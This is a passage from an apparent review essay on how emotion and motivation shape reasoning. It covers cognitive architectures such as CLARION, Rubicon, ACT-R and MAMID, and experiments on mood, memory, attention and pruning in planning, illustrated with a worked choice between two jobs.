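This is a good argument that any agent with urgent needs and limited processing should have an interrupt system. It is a weaker argument for affect, because an interrupt needs only a threshold and an order of priority. A smoke detector could interrupt a computer program without either having positive or negative states. Simon also conceded that his theory probably doesn't explain intense emotion in response to music.

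The philosopher Aaron Sloman's H-CogAff architecture adds the missing valence. *Modelling Behaviour Change using Cognitive Agent Simulations* (Kennedy, 2021) describes a simplified version with three layers. A reactive layer responds quickly to events. A deliberative layer works slowly, one step at a time, and can consider situations that don't exist. A metacognitive layer monitors and adjusts the other two. The agent tends to avoid negative states and stay in positive ones. An emotion is a positive or negative state that interrupts or modulates the current process, so it can bias deliberation without stopping it.

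Kennedy gives the example of Tom, who has stopped smoking but has just argued with a colleague. His bad mood brings a cigarette to mind, he judges that it would calm him, and he starts planning to smoke. A competing process evaluates smoking as a failure, but it needs more "affective force" than the first to win. The metacognitive layer could help by keeping a record of Tom's reasoning and detecting that his new desire contradicts his goal. Kennedy had not yet built the simulation, so it is unclear how well this would work. Detecting the contradiction takes only logic, but detection alone would not give Tom's resolution enough force to overcome the craving.

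### From needs to goals in CLARION

CLARION, an architecture by Ron Sun and colleagues, represents the competition between needs numerically. It has separate subsystems for action, general knowledge, motivation and metacognition. Each has an implicit level, usually a neural network, and an explicit level that uses rules. *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, by Wilson, Sun and Lynch, explains how the motivational and metacognitive subsystems work together.

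Drives belong to the implicit level. Some are bodily, such as those for food, sleep and safety, and others are social, such as those for belonging, achievement and fairness. Many drives can be active at once, but the agent pursues only one explicit goal at a time. It selects the goal in three steps:

1. It calculates the strength of each drive as gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline. The deficit is how far the need is unmet, or how sensitive the agent is to it. The stimulus is how relevant the present situation is to that need. The gain and baseline are settings that can differ between individuals.
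2. It calculates the strength of each possible goal by multiplying every drive by the goal's relevance to it and adding up the results.
3. The metacognitive subsystem selects the strongest goal, or selects at random in a way that favours stronger goals.

Wilson and colleagues give sample formulas for particular drives:

- Food = 0.95 × (0.30 × deficit or stimulus × deficit, whichever is larger)
- Belonging = 0.50 × stimulus × deficit + 0.20
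- Achievement = 0.40 × stimulus × deficit + 0.10

The first formula ensures that a hungry agent has some drive to find food even when there is none nearby.

Suppose the person comparing the two jobs could have lunch with friends instead. Stimulus times deficit is 0.6 for achievement and 0.2 for belonging, so these drives stay at strengths of 0.34 and 0.30. Comparing the jobs has a relevance of 1 to achievement and 0 to the other drives. Lunch has a relevance of 1 to food, 0.5 to belonging and 0 to achievement.

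| Moment | Food deficit | Food stimulus | Food drive | Strength of lunch | Strength of comparing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.207 | 0.34 |
| 1 p.m. | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.171 | 0.321 | 0.34 |
| 1 p.m., with a smell of cooking | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.285 | 0.435 | 0.34 |

The smell changes the goal from work to lunch because lunch serves two drives. The food drive is still weaker than the achievement drive, so an agent that served only its strongest drive would keep working. To stop agents from switching back and forth, CLARION can give the current goal a bonus. Here a bonus of 0.1 would raise the job goal's strength to 0.44, just enough to postpone lunch. If the agent selects at random instead, its chance of choosing each goal is proportional to e^(strength/τ), where τ sets how random the choice is. With τ at 0.1 and no bonus, the person would go to lunch about 72 per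 cent of the time.

CLARION's drives resemble affect in some ways. They vary in strength, and Wilson and colleagues sort them into drives to approach rewards and drives to avoid punishments. But the program needs only drives represented as numbers, and the modellers choose the gains and relevances used to rank goals.

In the formula, hunger also immediately strengthens the goal of eating, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to eat a food while hungry before they worked harder for it. CLARION could account for those results if the agent had to learn from experience how relevant each food is to hunger.

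A goal can also change because of how the reasoning is going. One person, asked whether Henry Kissinger was 6 feet 6 inches tall, answered that he couldn't be, because they would have known if he were. In a CLARION simulation of such answers, the agent first tries ordinary inference. If no conclusion becomes active enough, the metacognitive subsystem sets a new goal, to reason from the lack of knowledge. The agent then answers no if it knows a lot about the subject, and leaves the question open if it knows little. The simulation didn't use the motivational subsystem, so drives aren't the only thing that can redirect deliberation in CLARION.

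### Anxiety and explicit control

The metacognitive subsystem also sets how often the agent acts on explicit rules rather than implicit associations. *A Motivationally Based Computational Interpretation of Social Anxiety Induced Stereotype Bias* (Wilson, Sun and Mathews, 2010) used this to model an experiment by Lambert and colleagues. Its 127 participants saw a Black or white face for 200 milliseconds, then a tool or a gun for 100 milliseconds, and had about half a second to say which object it was. One group expected their answers to stay private, and the other expected to discuss them with the other participants. The group expecting a discussion was more anxious and made more stereotypical errors, such as mistaking a tool for a gun after a Black face.

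Anxiety could have strengthened the stereotype or weakened people's control over it. Lambert and colleagues separated these possibilities with two estimates:

- Control = the rate of correct answers when the stereotype suggests the right answer − the rate of stereotypical errors when it suggests the wrong one
- Bias = that rate of stereotypical errors ÷ (1 − control)

Control was about 0.60 in the private group and 0.53 in the public group. Bias after a Black face was 0.56 in both groups. Anxiety therefore seems to have reduced people's ability to override the stereotype without changing the stereotype itself.

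In the simulation, anxiety comes from a drive to obey social norms, which CLARION calls "honor". The agent's predisposition to anxiety runs from 0 to 5, and two formulas do the rest:

- Drive = tanh(*k* × predisposition), with *k* at 0.12 in private and 0.36 in public
- Probability of explicit control = 0.58 + 0.2 × drive − 0.38 × drive²

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off near 1. For an agent with a predisposition of 4, the drive is about 0.45 in private and 0.89 in public, so the probability of explicit control falls from 59 to 46 per cent. When explicit control fails, a neural network produces the response instead. The modellers had trained it on examples in which about 56 per cent of Black faces appeared with guns.

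The simulated agents used explicit control about 60 per cent of the time in private and 53 per cent in public, close to the human estimates. However, Wilson and colleagues had used Lambert's results to train the network and to choose the two drive curves, so the match is not an independent prediction. The simulation shows that a drive acting on control is enough to produce the pattern, but other mechanisms might too.

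Pressure can also affect people in the opposite way. Distraction theories hold that worry uses up resources that explicit reasoning needs. Explicit-monitoring theories hold that pressure makes people pay attention to the steps of a skill that works better without it. Beilock (2003) found that pressure impaired arithmetic only on difficult problems that people had not practised much, which supports distraction, but research on golf putting had consistently supported explicit monitoring. The curve in the stereotype simulation could hardly explain the putting results, because a weak drive raises the probability of explicit control only from 0.58 to a maximum of about 0.61. Wilson and Sun (2020), in *A Mechanistic Account of Stress-Induced Performance Degradation*, have since proposed an account in CLARION that combines elements of existing theories. The arithmetic results probably apply better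 than the putting results to someone choosing between two unfamiliar jobs.

Sun's group has applied CLARION's account of motivation widely. *The Effects of Performance Motivation* (Brooks, Wilson and Sun, 2012) uses it to explain how assigned goals affect performance in an air traffic control task. *A unified framework for interpreting a range of motivation-performance phenomena* (Dai, Sun and Bugrov, 2022) argues that it can reconcile many seemingly inconsistent findings about motivation and performance. This would strongly support the account if the same settings worked across tasks, but if modellers can choose a new curve for each task, the architecture could fit opposite results.

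### Moral judgement as a conflict of motives

Some psychologists describe difficult moral judgements as a conflict between emotion and reason. Their standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, someone can throw a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push someone into its path. Cushman (2013) explains that, on this theory, people reason about both versions, but pushing also arouses an automatic aversion to causing harm up close. This would explain why people judge the two cases differently and find the second one harder. *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, 2004), a brain-imaging study, reported that people use brain areas associated with abstract reasoning and control to resolve difficult dilemmas of the second kind.

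*Two Models of Moral Judgment* (Bretz and Sun, 2018) compares a computer model of an emotion–reason conflict theory with one based on motivation. The motivational model reproduced the human data that originally supported the conflict theory, and a wider range of findings. Bretz and Sun conclude that the motivational model is more accurate.

A motivational model can treat both choices as involving affect. In CLARION's terms, saving five people could serve a drive to care for others, while refusing to push could serve a drive to obey social norms. The agent would reason about which action serves which drive, but the conflict would be between the drives. This is close to Hume's view that only an impulse can oppose an impulse. The account also helps explain why calculating that five deaths are worse than one would move anyone to act.

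The wider fit is encouraging but not decisive, because a model with several drives has more adjustable parameters and might fit more data even if it were wrong. A stronger test would be to measure people's motives separately, set the model's drives to match, and then predict their judgements.

### Commitment in O'Reilly's Rubicon model

In CLARION, the current goal gets at most a bonus, but the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly thinks adopting a goal changes how the brain values everything that follows. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) distinguish between selecting a goal and being engaged in one in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*. O'Reilly's theory is now called Rubicon, after the river Caesar crossed when he committed to war. The psychologists Heckhausen and Gollwitzer proposed its core idea in 1987.

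O'Reilly and colleagues define a goal as a representation that links an affectively meaningful outcome, signs of progress towards it and a plan of action. Hunger is therefore not a goal. It makes the goal of eating more likely, but a person can ignore it while pursuing something else. Selection works roughly like this:

1. A cue, such as the smell of cooking, signals an outcome that may be available. The amygdala has learned to associate the cue with the outcome.
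2. Areas at the front of the brain represent the value of the outcome, the effort it would take and a possible plan. They influence one another until they settle on a combination that fits.
3. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, accept or reject the proposal. In the program that implements the theory, according to *Rubicon Goal-Driven Motivated Behavior Model*, cells for a given outcome can respond only if the matching drive is active, so a smell of food leads to a goal only in a hungry agent.
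4. If they accept it, the frontal areas keep the goal, the plan and the estimates active until the agent succeeds or gives up.

For harder decisions, the brain may have to consider plans one after another. *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) proposes that some brain areas quickly suggest a candidate plan and others then make predictions about it.

O'Reilly and colleagues think people are most critical when selecting a goal, because committing to it rules out other options and failing would be unpleasant. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon*, the theory's current statement, uses this idea to explain procrastination. People put off their taxes because they compare the effort with easier options, but once they start, they find the work less bad than they feared.

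Once a person commits to a goal, progress towards it matters most. O'Reilly and colleagues give the example of solitaire, which Carruthers uses to argue that a goal can form without valence. On O'Reilly's theory, each small step towards finishing the game releases dopamine and reinforces the next, so the player keeps going even if the game seemed worthless beforehand.

Whether this makes valence part of the goal again depends on what dopamine does. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience states that people experience the burst of dopamine at success as happiness or satisfaction. But Berridge and Robinson's experiment suggests that rats don't need dopamine to enjoy a reward. Rubicon is therefore a more convincing explanation of why people persist than of what they enjoy.

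The theory also risks making affect part of every goal by definition. Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Emotion* defines emotion as the activity of evolved brain systems that guide an organism towards satisfying its needs, and it uses "affect" and "emotion" almost interchangeably. On this definition, hunger and thirst play the same role as emotions. Rubicon is therefore a theory about animals with such brain systems, and it leaves open whether other agents could commit to goals without them.

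Commitment could be useful to any agent. An agent that picks the right action 95 per cent of the time will complete a plan that needs twenty right actions in a row only about 36 per cent of the time. Keeping to a plan can reduce such errors. A wholehearted attempt is also more informative, because an agent that fails without really trying can't tell whether the plan was bad. But Rubicon's builders treat the claim that these benefits outweigh the missed opportunities as a hypothesis.

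Some human evidence suggests that commitment changes what people attend to. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between continuing with a goal and abandoning their progress for a better option. In a separate task, those who persisted more also paid more attention to things related to the goal. Holton and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 people and studied 26 patients with brain damage, and they argue that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, one of the frontal areas in O'Reilly's theory, drives this commitment. The link with attention fits Rubicon well, but it doesn't show that affect produces the commitment.

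### Giving up

An agent that never gave up could pursue an impossible goal indefinitely. Giving up is hard to model because the moment when an expected reward fails to arrive looks like any other moment when nothing happens. In Rubicon, the agent can recognise the failure because it has kept the expected outcome active since it chose the goal.

The decision to give up has its own mechanism, which O'Reilly places mainly in the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain that combines signs that the goal is taking longer or becoming less certain than expected. The agent may first try harder or change its plan. O'Reilly and colleagues think people are much more willing to change plans than to abandon goals. Someone who took job B and found the training useless would probably look for another course before giving up on the job. If the agent does give up, dopamine falls, which people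 experience as disappointment, and the brain revises its estimates for the next choice.

Simon's programs could also abandon a goal after a set time or a series of failed attempts. Rubicon adds a comparison with what the agent expected at the start and a way to learn from the difference. A program could do both with stored numbers, so not every agent needs disappointment. It matters to the theory as part of an account of how animals learn.

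Strong commitment also makes it harder to respond to new opportunities. Rubicon reduces this problem by keeping each goal active only briefly. O'Reilly and colleagues originally allowed a goal to stay active for hours or even a few days, but the current theory limits it to seconds or minutes, with longer projects in the background. Someone comparing jobs could then soon reconsider lunch. But a kitchen fire needs a response before the next choice of goal, so even this agent would need something like Simon's interrupt.

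## Attention and memory: how affect selects what reasoning works on

After someone has settled on a goal, affect can still change their conclusion by changing which facts they reason from. Suppose the person comparing the two jobs judges B's chance of success by thinking of people who made a similar move. If eight of the ten people who come to mind did well, the chance looks like 0.8 and B is the better job. On an anxious day, more of the failures may come to mind, and the same arithmetic gives a lower number. The reasoning is sound on both days, so checking it wouldn't reveal a problem. The person would have to ask whether those ten people were a fair sample, and they would need to rely on memory to answer that too.

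People seem to estimate chances in roughly this way. *Memory and Probability* presents a model in which people judge how likely something is by retrieving experiences from memory. The model explains why they overestimate an unlikely event when something reminds them of it and neglect it otherwise.

In *Memory accessibility and probability judgments*, researchers changed people's moods with the Velten procedure, in which participants read out cheerful or gloomy statements about themselves. The moods changed how quickly participants recalled pleasant and unpleasant events, and the kinds of event they recalled faster also came to seem more likely in future. Mood can also influence a judgement directly, when people treat their feelings as evidence, but the size of the mood change didn't account for the link between recall speed and judged likelihood.

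### Mood and recall

Psychologists distinguish two ways mood could select memories. In mood-congruent memory, people remember things whose content fits their mood, so a gloomy person recalls failed ventures. In mood-dependent memory, people remember what they learned in a similar mood, so a gloomy person could equally recall a success story heard on another gloomy day.

The evidence for mood-dependent memory is unreliable. In an experiment by Gordon Bower and colleagues in the 1970s, hypnotised people learned one list of words while happy and another while sad. They later recalled 70 per cent of the words when their mood matched the mood they had learned them in, and 46 per cent when it didn't. Bower and Mayer (1985), in *Failure to replicate mood-dependent retrieval*, repeated the experiment with 48 students. Among students who had learned the two lists in opposite moods, those who returned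 to the mood of the first list retained 49 per cent of it, while those in the other mood retained 53 per cent. A more complicated measure did show the effect, but Bower and Mayer distrusted it and called mood-dependent retrieval an "evanescent will-o'-the-wisp".

The difference between the two results was left unexplained. One possibility considered was that half of the original participants were mental health professionals in a hypnosis workshop led by the experimenter, who may have entered the moods more fully or been keener to produce the expected result. *Are Real Moods Required to Reveal Mood-Congruent and Mood-Dependent Memory?* tested whether play-acting could explain such effects by asking students to pretend to be happy or sad. Pretended moods affected their memories of their own lives very differently from real moods, so play-acting is unlikely to explain everything. *Searching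 for Mood Dependent Memory* examines whether the effect depends on the material, particularly whether people are more likely to forget ideas they generated themselves when their mood changes. If they are, mood-dependent memory could matter more for deliberation than the word-list experiments suggest.

Mood-congruent memory has better support. In Bower and Mayer's experiment, students learned pleasant words better when happy and unpleasant words better when sad. But their mood during recall made no clear difference, and that is the mood that would matter to someone thinking back over other people's careers. *Mood-congruent memory revisited* (Faul and LaBar, 2023) reviews experiments that induced moods in healthy people. When recalling their own lives, participants often favored events that fitted their mood, and they sometimes "remembered" mood-fitting items they had never seen. But people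 also recall things that conflict with their mood in order to improve it, so an anxious person might think of successes for reassurance. *Mood During Consolidation Retroactively Biases Memory for Past Emotional Events* reports that a mood that starts after an event can also bias later memory of it.

The size of the bias is easiest to judge in depression, which researchers have studied extensively. *A meta-analytic review of the relationship between explicit memory bias and depression* (Everaert, Vrijsen and colleagues, 2022) combined 153 studies and found a bias of about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = 0.24). In people who had recovered, the overall bias was not statistically significant (g = 0.13), but it was significant in studies that first put them in a low mood or under stress (g = 0.27, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.004 to 0.54). This fits the idea that a current mood brings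 out the bias, although the second estimate is imprecise. Results also varied widely between studies. A bias this small would rarely change a decision between two very different options, but the two jobs are close enough for it to matter.

### Anxiety and attention

People can't reason from something they never noticed, so attention could bias a conclusion before memory does. The usual test for biased attention is the dot-probe task. A threatening picture or word appears briefly alongside a neutral one, then a dot replaces one of them. Participants press a key in response to the dot. If they are faster when it replaces the threatening item, they were presumably already attending to that spot.

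*Threat-related attentional bias in anxious and nonanxious individuals* (Bar-Haim, Lamy and colleagues, 2007) combined 172 studies that used this and other tests. It found a moderate bias towards threat in anxious people (d = 0.45), even when they were not aware of seeing the threat. For years, researchers assumed the bias was real and tried to treat anxiety by using training to reduce the bias.

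Kruijt, Parsons and Fox (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Bias at Baseline in RCTs of Attention Bias Modification*, point out that the dot-probe evidence from people with a diagnosed anxiety disorder came from small groups. A single study would need about 99 patients and 99 healthy people to reliably detect a difference of the reported size, and none had come close to that number. Kruijt and colleagues therefore collected the scores recorded before training in 13 treatment trials. Journals had little reason to reject a trial for finding no bias before training, so selective publication should affect these scores less. Among 1,005 patients, the average bias was 1.8 milliseconds, not significantly different from zero.

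The task itself may be at fault. *No Evidence of Reliability Across 36 Variations of the Emotional Dot-Probe Task* tested 9,600 people and found that no version had a reliability above zero, meaning that a person's score on some trials did not predict their score on the rest. Such a test can't identify which people are more biased, so failing to find a link between individual scores and anxiety is weak evidence that there is none. But averaging over 1,005 patients should still reveal a bias that most of them share, so Kruijt and colleagues' result remains good evidence against a general bias in this task.

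Anxious people might differ in the direction of their attentional bias. Zvielli, Bernstein and Koster (2014), in *Dynamics of Attentional Bias to Threat in Anxious Adults*, classified 34 per cent of 106 highly anxious people as attending towards threats and 21 per cent as attending away from them. Another 34 per cent attended towards some kinds of threat and away from others. An average would hide these differences, but the task is so unreliable that it is hard to know how many of them are real.

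Better measures may settle the matter. *Behavioral and ERP measures of attentional bias to threat* (Kappenman, Farrens and colleagues, 2014) describes an electrical brain signal that shows substantial orienting to threat and is moderately reliable, but the study found no correlation with anxiety. Threats may briefly attract almost everyone's attention. *Attentional biases to signals of negative information* (Basanovic, 2024) used cues that signal unpleasant information, because researchers can measure attention to these cues more reliably than attention to the unpleasant pictures themselves. But these tasks measure attention over about a second. Someone comparing jobs may spend an hour reading about them, and a bias over that hour could be larger, smaller or of a different kind.

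### A proposed extension of the Common Model

The basic Common Model of Cognition cannot produce these biases because it has no agreed place for emotion. In 2024, Rosenbloom and colleagues proposed adding two linked modules.

| | Emotion module | Metacognitive assessment module |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | Signals from the body, perceptions, appraisals and other contents of working memory | Activity inside the other modules, their communication with working memory, and working memory itself |
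| Produces | A set of numbers, such as valence and arousal | Simple appraisals, such as surprise and familiarity |
| Changes | The body, working memory, what passes between the other modules and working memory, and how those modules operate | Working memory and the emotion module |

The metacognitive assessment module works like a set of fixed sensors that monitor the mind instead of the world. One sensor could register the feeling of knowing, the sense that an answer is in memory before one has retrieved it. The module affects the older modules only through the emotion module, which could change what declarative memory retrieves or which action procedural memory selects. The emotion module could also supply the reward from which procedural memory learns.

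Rosenbloom and colleagues divide emotion into "hot", "warm" and "cold" aspects. Their proposal covers only the warm aspects, which are what the architecture itself does with emotion. The hot aspects are bodily, such as a racing heart. The cold aspects are ordinary reasoning about one's own or other people's emotions, such as working out who is to blame for a loss.

Suppose an unexpected letter offers someone job B. The sensors register surprise, and the person reasons that the job pays well but that the initial cost threatens their savings. The emotion module receives these sensory and reasoned appraisals along with signals from the body. In one simple version, it would add up the appraisals without their signs to get the emotion's intensity, and with their signs to get its valence. If the pay counted as +0.5, the threat as −0.7 and nothing else mattered, the intensity would be 1.2 and the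 valence −0.2.

The proposal grew out of a workshop in June 2022, where participants sketched a single affect module in the final session. Four of the researchers developed the idea and then emailed the participants twice to seek a consensus, first asking for free comments and then sending a questionnaire. They did not reach a consensus even within this group, and they did not go on to ask the wider field. Several questions remain open, including whether metacognitive assessment is a separate module or just sensors scattered among the other modules.

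The proposal allows mood to affect memory but does not specify how. It is consistent with a sad person recalling failures and also with one recalling successes to cheer up. Predicting which will happen requires an explicit rule for retrieval.

### Valence and arousal in ACT-R

ACT-R, a long-established architecture, already has such a rule, though without affect. Every fact in declarative memory has an activation, and the agent is more likely to retrieve facts with higher activation:

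activation = B + S + P + noise

*S* depends on how closely the fact is connected with what the agent is thinking about, and *P* on how well it matches what the agent is looking for. Because of the random noise, the agent doesn't always retrieve the strongest memory. *B* reflects how often and how recently the agent has used the fact. At ACT-R's usual rate of forgetting, and leaving out a constant, *B* is ln(Σ *t*^−0.5), where *t* is the time since each use. A memory used 4 and 16 days ago has a *B* of ln(0.5 + 0.25), or about −0.29. If the agent also used it yesterday, *B* rises to ln(1.75), or about 0.56.

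Juvina, Larue and Hough (2018), in *Modeling Valuation and Core Affect in a Cognitive Architecture*, add a valence and an arousal to each memory. The version in Larue, Hough and Juvina (2017), in *A core-affect model of decision making in simple and complex tasks*, gives these weights of 1 and 2:

activation = B + S + P + V + 2 × |V| + noise

*V* is the memory's valence. The agent learns it from the rewards that follow the memory's use, with the same kind of formula that updates a habit. Arousal is the absolute value of *V*. A memory with a valence of +1 therefore gains 3, one with −1 gains 1, and a neutral one gains nothing. Unpleasant memories come to mind more easily than neutral ones, and pleasant memories come to mind most easily.

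This is enough to reverse the choice between the two jobs. Suppose the person retrieves successes and failures at odds of 4 to 1 and uses the proportion of successes to estimate B's chance of success. Then a friend fails, with very bad results. With a learning rate of 0.2, a reward of −4.9 lowers the valence of failure memories from 0 to −0.98. Their activation rises by −0.98 + 2 × 0.98 = 0.98. If the chance of retrieving a memory is proportional to e^activation (a softmax rule with a temperature of 1), the estimated odds of success fall to 4 ÷ e^0.98, or about 1.5 to 1.

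| Activation added to failures | Odds of recalling a success | Judged chance of success | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 42 |
| 0.50 | 2.4 to 1 | 0.71 | 29 |
| 0.80 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.64 | 20 |
| 0.98 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 | 14 |

The person values B at 14, which is less than A's guaranteed 20, so they take A. They have calculated correctly from what came to mind, and they have not become more cautious about risk or less interested in money.

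The example depends on the successes having no valence. If they had a valence of +0.98, they would gain 2.94, and the judged chance of success would rise to about 0.97. With these weights the model leans towards optimism, so it doesn't make emotional people pessimistic in general. The model's mood is a weighted sum of the valences of everything the agent could currently retrieve. Changes in mood serve as rewards for learning the value of new things, but a bad mood doesn't directly bring bad memories to mind. In most mood experiments, by contrast, a temporary mood changes the recall of existing memories.

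Larue and colleagues used the model to explain when focusing on feelings helps. In experiments by Dijksterhuis and by Mikels and their colleagues, people learned the good and bad features of four cars and then chose one. The best car had 75 per cent good features, two had 50 per cent and the worst had 25 per cent. When each car had four features, people who focused on details did slightly but not significantly better than people who focused on their feelings. When each car had twelve, people who focused on feelings did clearly better.

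In the simulation, an agent that focuses on details stores every feature and later counts the good ones it can still retrieve. With 48 features to remember, it forgets too many. An agent that focuses on feelings updates each car's valence as it goes and picks the car with the highest activation. More features give it more chances to learn, so it does better with twelve per car than with four. The simulation reproduced the human pattern over 50 runs, although the detail-focused agent did worse than people on the harder task. Affective bias can therefore help any agent with limited memory, as long as the ratings it summarises are worth following.

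However, if good and bad features act as equal and opposite rewards, the arousal term should have the odd effect of making the agent mistakenly choose the worst car more often than either average one. The two average cars end up with a valence near 0, while the worst car has a negative valence, and the arousal term gives it extra activation for being memorable. Anyone with the original choices could check whether people also choose the worst car more often than either average one.

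ACT-R may be able to represent some effects of emotion without new terms. *Emotional Parameters in Cognitive Architecture* fitted the existing model to people's recall of digits. In the second of two experiments, participants' anxiety correlated with the activation a memory needed for retrieval and with the penalty for a poor match. Anxiety would then change the settings of memory as a whole, which could explain general forgetfulness but not why failures in particular come to mind.

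### Thirst and fear in ACT-R

*A hybrid cognitive architecture with primal affect and physiology* (Dancy, 2019) describes ACT-R/Φ, which connects the ACT-R architecture to HumMod, a simulation of human organs and hormones. A SEEKING module responds to needs such as thirst, and a FEAR module responds to things such as pain and loud noises. Another module links memories to the affective states in which they formed, and activates a memory more strongly the more the agent's present state resembles the linked one. A frightened agent therefore tends to remember other times when it was afraid.

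Goals are also memories in this architecture, so thirst can influence which goal the agent pursues by making some goals more active. Its retrieval rule is a form of mood-dependent memory, an effect that Bower and Mayer failed to replicate. The rule may work better for fear, because events that people experienced while afraid usually also have frightening content, so mood-congruent memory would produce much the same result.

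Dancy tested the model on an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people could accept an unfair share of some water or reject it, leaving both sides with none. About 50 per cent of those made thirsty by a salt solution accepted, compared with 27 per cent of the others. The simulation produced 49 and 26 per cent, but Dancy had chosen a different setting for each group to get the closest match. The difference between the two human groups was also not statistically significant. People who accepted did report feeling thirstier than those who rejected, but the simulated agent responds to the concentration of its blood and has no separate measure of felt thirst. Dancy's prediction that thirsty people will accept slightly unfair offers 81 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for others, is more useful because new experiments could test it.

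Dancy and Schwartz applied the architecture to a gambling game in *A computational cognitive-affective model of decision-making*. Participants picked cards from four decks, two of which lost money overall. Each time they chose a losing deck, a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant picture appeared for 17 milliseconds. The model matched the neutral group's scores well (r² = 0.94) but the unpleasant group's much less well (r² = 0.56). Dancy and Schwartz conclude that it underestimated the effect of the pictures. But the three groups didn't differ significantly among the 93 participants they analysed, so there may have been little effect to model.

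### Attention in Sigma and MAMID

Two other architectures let affect influence attention. In Sigma, which Rosenbloom and colleagues cite as a precedent for their proposal, attention controls how much detail the system preserves as information passes within and between its modules. Attention depends on desirability and on surprise, which Sigma calculates by monitoring its own learning. The system preserves more detail about surprising or desirable items, so later reasoning has more information to use.

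Only desirability has valence. A filter based on surprise, for example, would pick out an unexpected clause in a contract whether it was good or bad news.

Eva Hudlicka's MAMID represents emotions and personality as settings that control properties of the architecture's modules, such as speed and capacity. Anxiety reduces how much the agent can process at once and makes it process threatening information first. Suppose a calm agent considers six facts about job B, two of them threatening, while an anxious agent has room for only three. The anxious agent takes both threats and one other fact, so threats make up two thirds of what it reasons from, compared with one third for the calm agent. It also leaves out three facts that it could have used to correct the impression.

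This model shows how a bias in attention could distort careful reasoning, but not that anxiety causes such a bias in people, because the modeller builds it in. The anxious agent's smaller capacity and its priority for threats are separate assumptions. If the second turned out to be wrong, as the dot-probe results suggest it might be, an anxious agent would still reason from fewer facts than a calm one, but those facts would be no more threatening on average.

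## Planning: how an expected loss cuts the search short

Someone who has noticed and remembered every relevant fact about job B can still undervalue it by not thinking far enough ahead. A planner usually can't search the whole tree of actions and results, because K options at each of N steps give K^N sequences. In chess, each player has about thirty moves to choose from, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering about 810,000 sequences.

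*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways people seem to limit their search when planning. They may look only a few steps ahead, use values learned from experience instead of searching further, or abandon unpromising branches (pruning).

Some pruning is safe. Suppose a planner knows that job A is worth 20 and has reached a loss of 70 on job B's branch. If the most it could gain after that loss is 80, B is worth at most 10, and the planner can safely drop it. Some search programs prune this way, but Huys and colleagues point out that the method takes a lot of computation and relies on information that people rarely have. They propose that people use a cruder rule and stop at a large loss, whatever might follow.

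### A task with rewards behind losses

To test this, Huys and colleagues trained 46 volunteers to find their way around six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes. Participants had to learn the layout well enough to reach a target in nine out of ten attempts. They then learned what each move paid. Most moves won or lost 20 pence, but some lost a large sum, often with a gain of 140 pence available on a later move.

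In each of 48 rounds, participants started in a random box and made between two and eight moves, trying to earn as much as possible. In half the rounds, they had to enter their last two to four moves together, without feedback, so they couldn't just react to each result. The analysis used the last 24 rounds.

The large loss was 140 pence for 15 participants, 100 for 16 and 70 for the other 15. This changed the price of pruning. For one starting box with three moves to make, the best totals were:

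| Large loss | Best route through the loss | Best route around it | Cost of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −140 − 20 + 140 = −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 100 | −100 − 20 + 140 = +20 | −20 | 40 |
| 70 | −70 − 20 + 140 = +50 | −20 | 70 |

Pruning never left the first group worse off, because there was always an equally good route that avoided the loss. People who adjusted their pruning to its consequences should therefore have pruned less when the loss was 70.

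### Two chances of stopping

Huys and colleagues compared several models of the choices. The simplest assumed that people searched the whole tree, and it favoured the move they actually made 77 per cent of the time. A better model gave people some chance, γ, of stopping after each move and treating everything beyond it as worth nothing:

value of a move = immediate gain or loss + (1 − γ) × value of the best continuation

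The fit improved again when the model had separate chances of stopping the search after a large loss and after any other move. The chance of stopping was higher after a large loss for 40 of the 46 participants. The best model, which also included a learned attraction to certain boxes, matched 91 per cent of choices.

Loss aversion could produce similar behaviour. A sequence of −20, −100 and +140 earns 20 in total, but someone who stops at the loss of 100 values it at −120. So does someone who considers all three moves but feels the loss of 100 as if it were 240. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models that could give each gain and loss its own weight. Participants weighed large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as large gains, but the models still had to include pruning to explain their choices.

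Participants pruned about as much when it led to worse outcomes as when it did not. Huys and colleagues conclude from this that pruning is a Pavlovian reaction. This is plausible, but pruning could instead be a habit, since habits also persist regardless of their consequences. Large losses often signal bad plans in everyday life, so people may have learned to stop at them. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in pruning.

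People in the group with a loss of 70 readily accepted it when it came at the start of a short sequence and led to the gain of 140. They missed the same opportunity more often when it lay deeper in a longer sequence. The model reproduces this pattern with fixed chances of stopping, because the two kinds of stopping combine differently at different depths. The pattern therefore does not show that people pruned more readily as the problem became harder.

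### Job B with an interrupted search

Suppose the person comparing the two jobs continues past the loss of 70 with probability 0.6. The rest of job B is worth 0.8 × 140 = 112, so the model gives:

value of B = −70 + 0.6 × 112 = −2.8

The person chooses job A because it is worth 20, while their estimate for job B averages −2.8. They know the correct probability and amounts, and every calculation they make is correct. The −2.8 is an average over many attempts to think job B through. They reach the end and get 42 on 60 per cent of attempts, and stop at −70 on the rest. B's average stays above A's value only if they continue at least about 80 per cent of the time.

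In CLARION, an anxious agent relies less on explicit reasoning altogether, whereas here the person still reasons explicitly but leaves one branch unfinished. The mistake is probably more likely in a longer plan than in the simple version of the example, since Huys's participants often accepted an early loss when the sequence was short. Presentation may also matter, because someone who reads that job B brings an average gain of 42 sees no separate loss to stop at.

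### Replications, brain imaging and depression

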